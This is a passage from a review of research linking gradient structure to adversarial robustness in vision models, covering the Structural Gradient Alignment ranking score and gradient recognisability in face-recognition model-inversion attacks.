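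Their evidence shows that off-manifold robustness, alignment and robust training go together as the hypothesis predicts. It doesn't show that off-manifold robustness causes resistance to attacks. To show that, researchers would have to reduce the off-manifold part of the gradient without changing the on-manifold part, then run AutoAttack.

### Ranking networks by the structure of their gradients

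Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, asked whether gradient structure can rank networks by robustness without an attack. To compute their score, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), they take the loss gradient at an image, keep only the sign of each entry (discarding small entries in some settings), and smooth the result. They then mark the strongest edges in both the gradient and the image, measure how well the two edge maps match, and average over a few images. Adding the same function to every logit doesn't change the score, because it uses the loss gradient.

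The tests covered 38 systems in four groups: two of image classifiers, one of models that match images with text, and one of models that answer questions about images. With ten unlabelled photographs of faces or places, SGA ranked 83.72% of model pairs in the same order as a 50-step PGD attack did, averaged over the groups and photograph sources. A random order would match 50%.

Agreement was highest for 13 ImageNet classifiers tested under L2 attacks, reaching 96.94% with face photographs. One classifier was a standard network, and the other 12 were three architectures, each adversarially trained at four radii from 0.1 to 1.0. SGA evidently detects differences in training strength that may be hard to see in pictures of the gradients.

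To test how much the agreement depended on spatial layout, Wang and colleagues shuffled the positions of the gradient entries while keeping their values. Average agreement fell to 62.08%, so the layout carries information about robustness that the values alone don't. The drop was much smaller for the 13 L2 classifiers with face photographs, from 96.94% to 88.77%. Some SGA settings drop gradient entries below a fixed size, so the gradient's length may account for part of the ranking. Shuffling changes only the measurement, not the network, so it doesn't show that the layout makes a network robust.

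SGA also has 4,608 possible settings. Wang and colleagues choose the setting that spreads the networks' scores most widely, which requires no information about robustness. Using the correct robustness order to choose the setting raised agreement to 97.82%, but an evaluator wouldn't know that order in practice. One vision-language model was the most robust in its group of seven under PGD, but SGA usually ranked it fifth.

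All but two of the visual models were adversarially trained, so the study mostly compares degrees and kinds of adversarial training. It includes no network with aligned gradients but little robustness, such as JARN, which would be the obvious test of whether SGA could replace attacks. Wang and colleagues don't claim that it can. They present it as a low-compute way to choose which models to attack first, and say that the theoretical link between structural alignment and robustness is an open problem.

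They do suggest that raising a network's structural alignment might also improve its robustness, citing the experiments by Ganz and colleagues and by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. But one variant that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested matched its saliency map to the image's edges and gained almost no robustness, so if developers trained networks to score well on SGA, the score might stop tracking robustness.

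### Recognisable gradients in inversion attacks

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* compares the gradients of face-recognition networks during attacks that try to reconstruct the people in the training data. It plots the loss gradient at images the attack generated, for two people at an early and a late stage. More robust networks generally had more recognisable gradients, and those of adversarially trained networks traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. Recognisability was judged by eye on generated images, and the plots normalise the gradients, which hides any difference in length.

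A network trained with NegLS, a privacy defence that doesn't use adversarial training, also had gradients that traced facial features. According to the paper, NegLS appears to improve privacy without the expected loss of robustness, so this isn't a clear case of alignment without robustness.

The paper also tests whether alignment predicts how many identities an attack can recover, measuring alignment with Peng and colleagues' score for how closely the gradients follow the generator's manifold. On held-out networks, the alignment score had a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.085, where 1 is perfect prediction. Clean and adversarial accuracy together had a pseudo-$R^2$ between 0.598 and 0.740, depending on the attack and the classifier that judged the reconstructions. If alignment and robustness were nearly the same property, they should predict the number of recovered identities about equally well. But the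 alignment score depends on the path the attack takes, so measurement error may explain some of its weak predictive power.

One network in the paper was deliberately trained to be less robust, which comes closer to an intervention. Its clean accuracy on one face dataset was 94.1%, compared with 94.3% for the undefended network, while the success rate of the standard inversion attack fell from 82.3% to 5.8%. Lowering robustness therefore seems to make a network's gradients less useful for reconstructing a face. Because the experiment changed robustness and measured reconstruction, it can't show whether changing the gradients would affect robustness.
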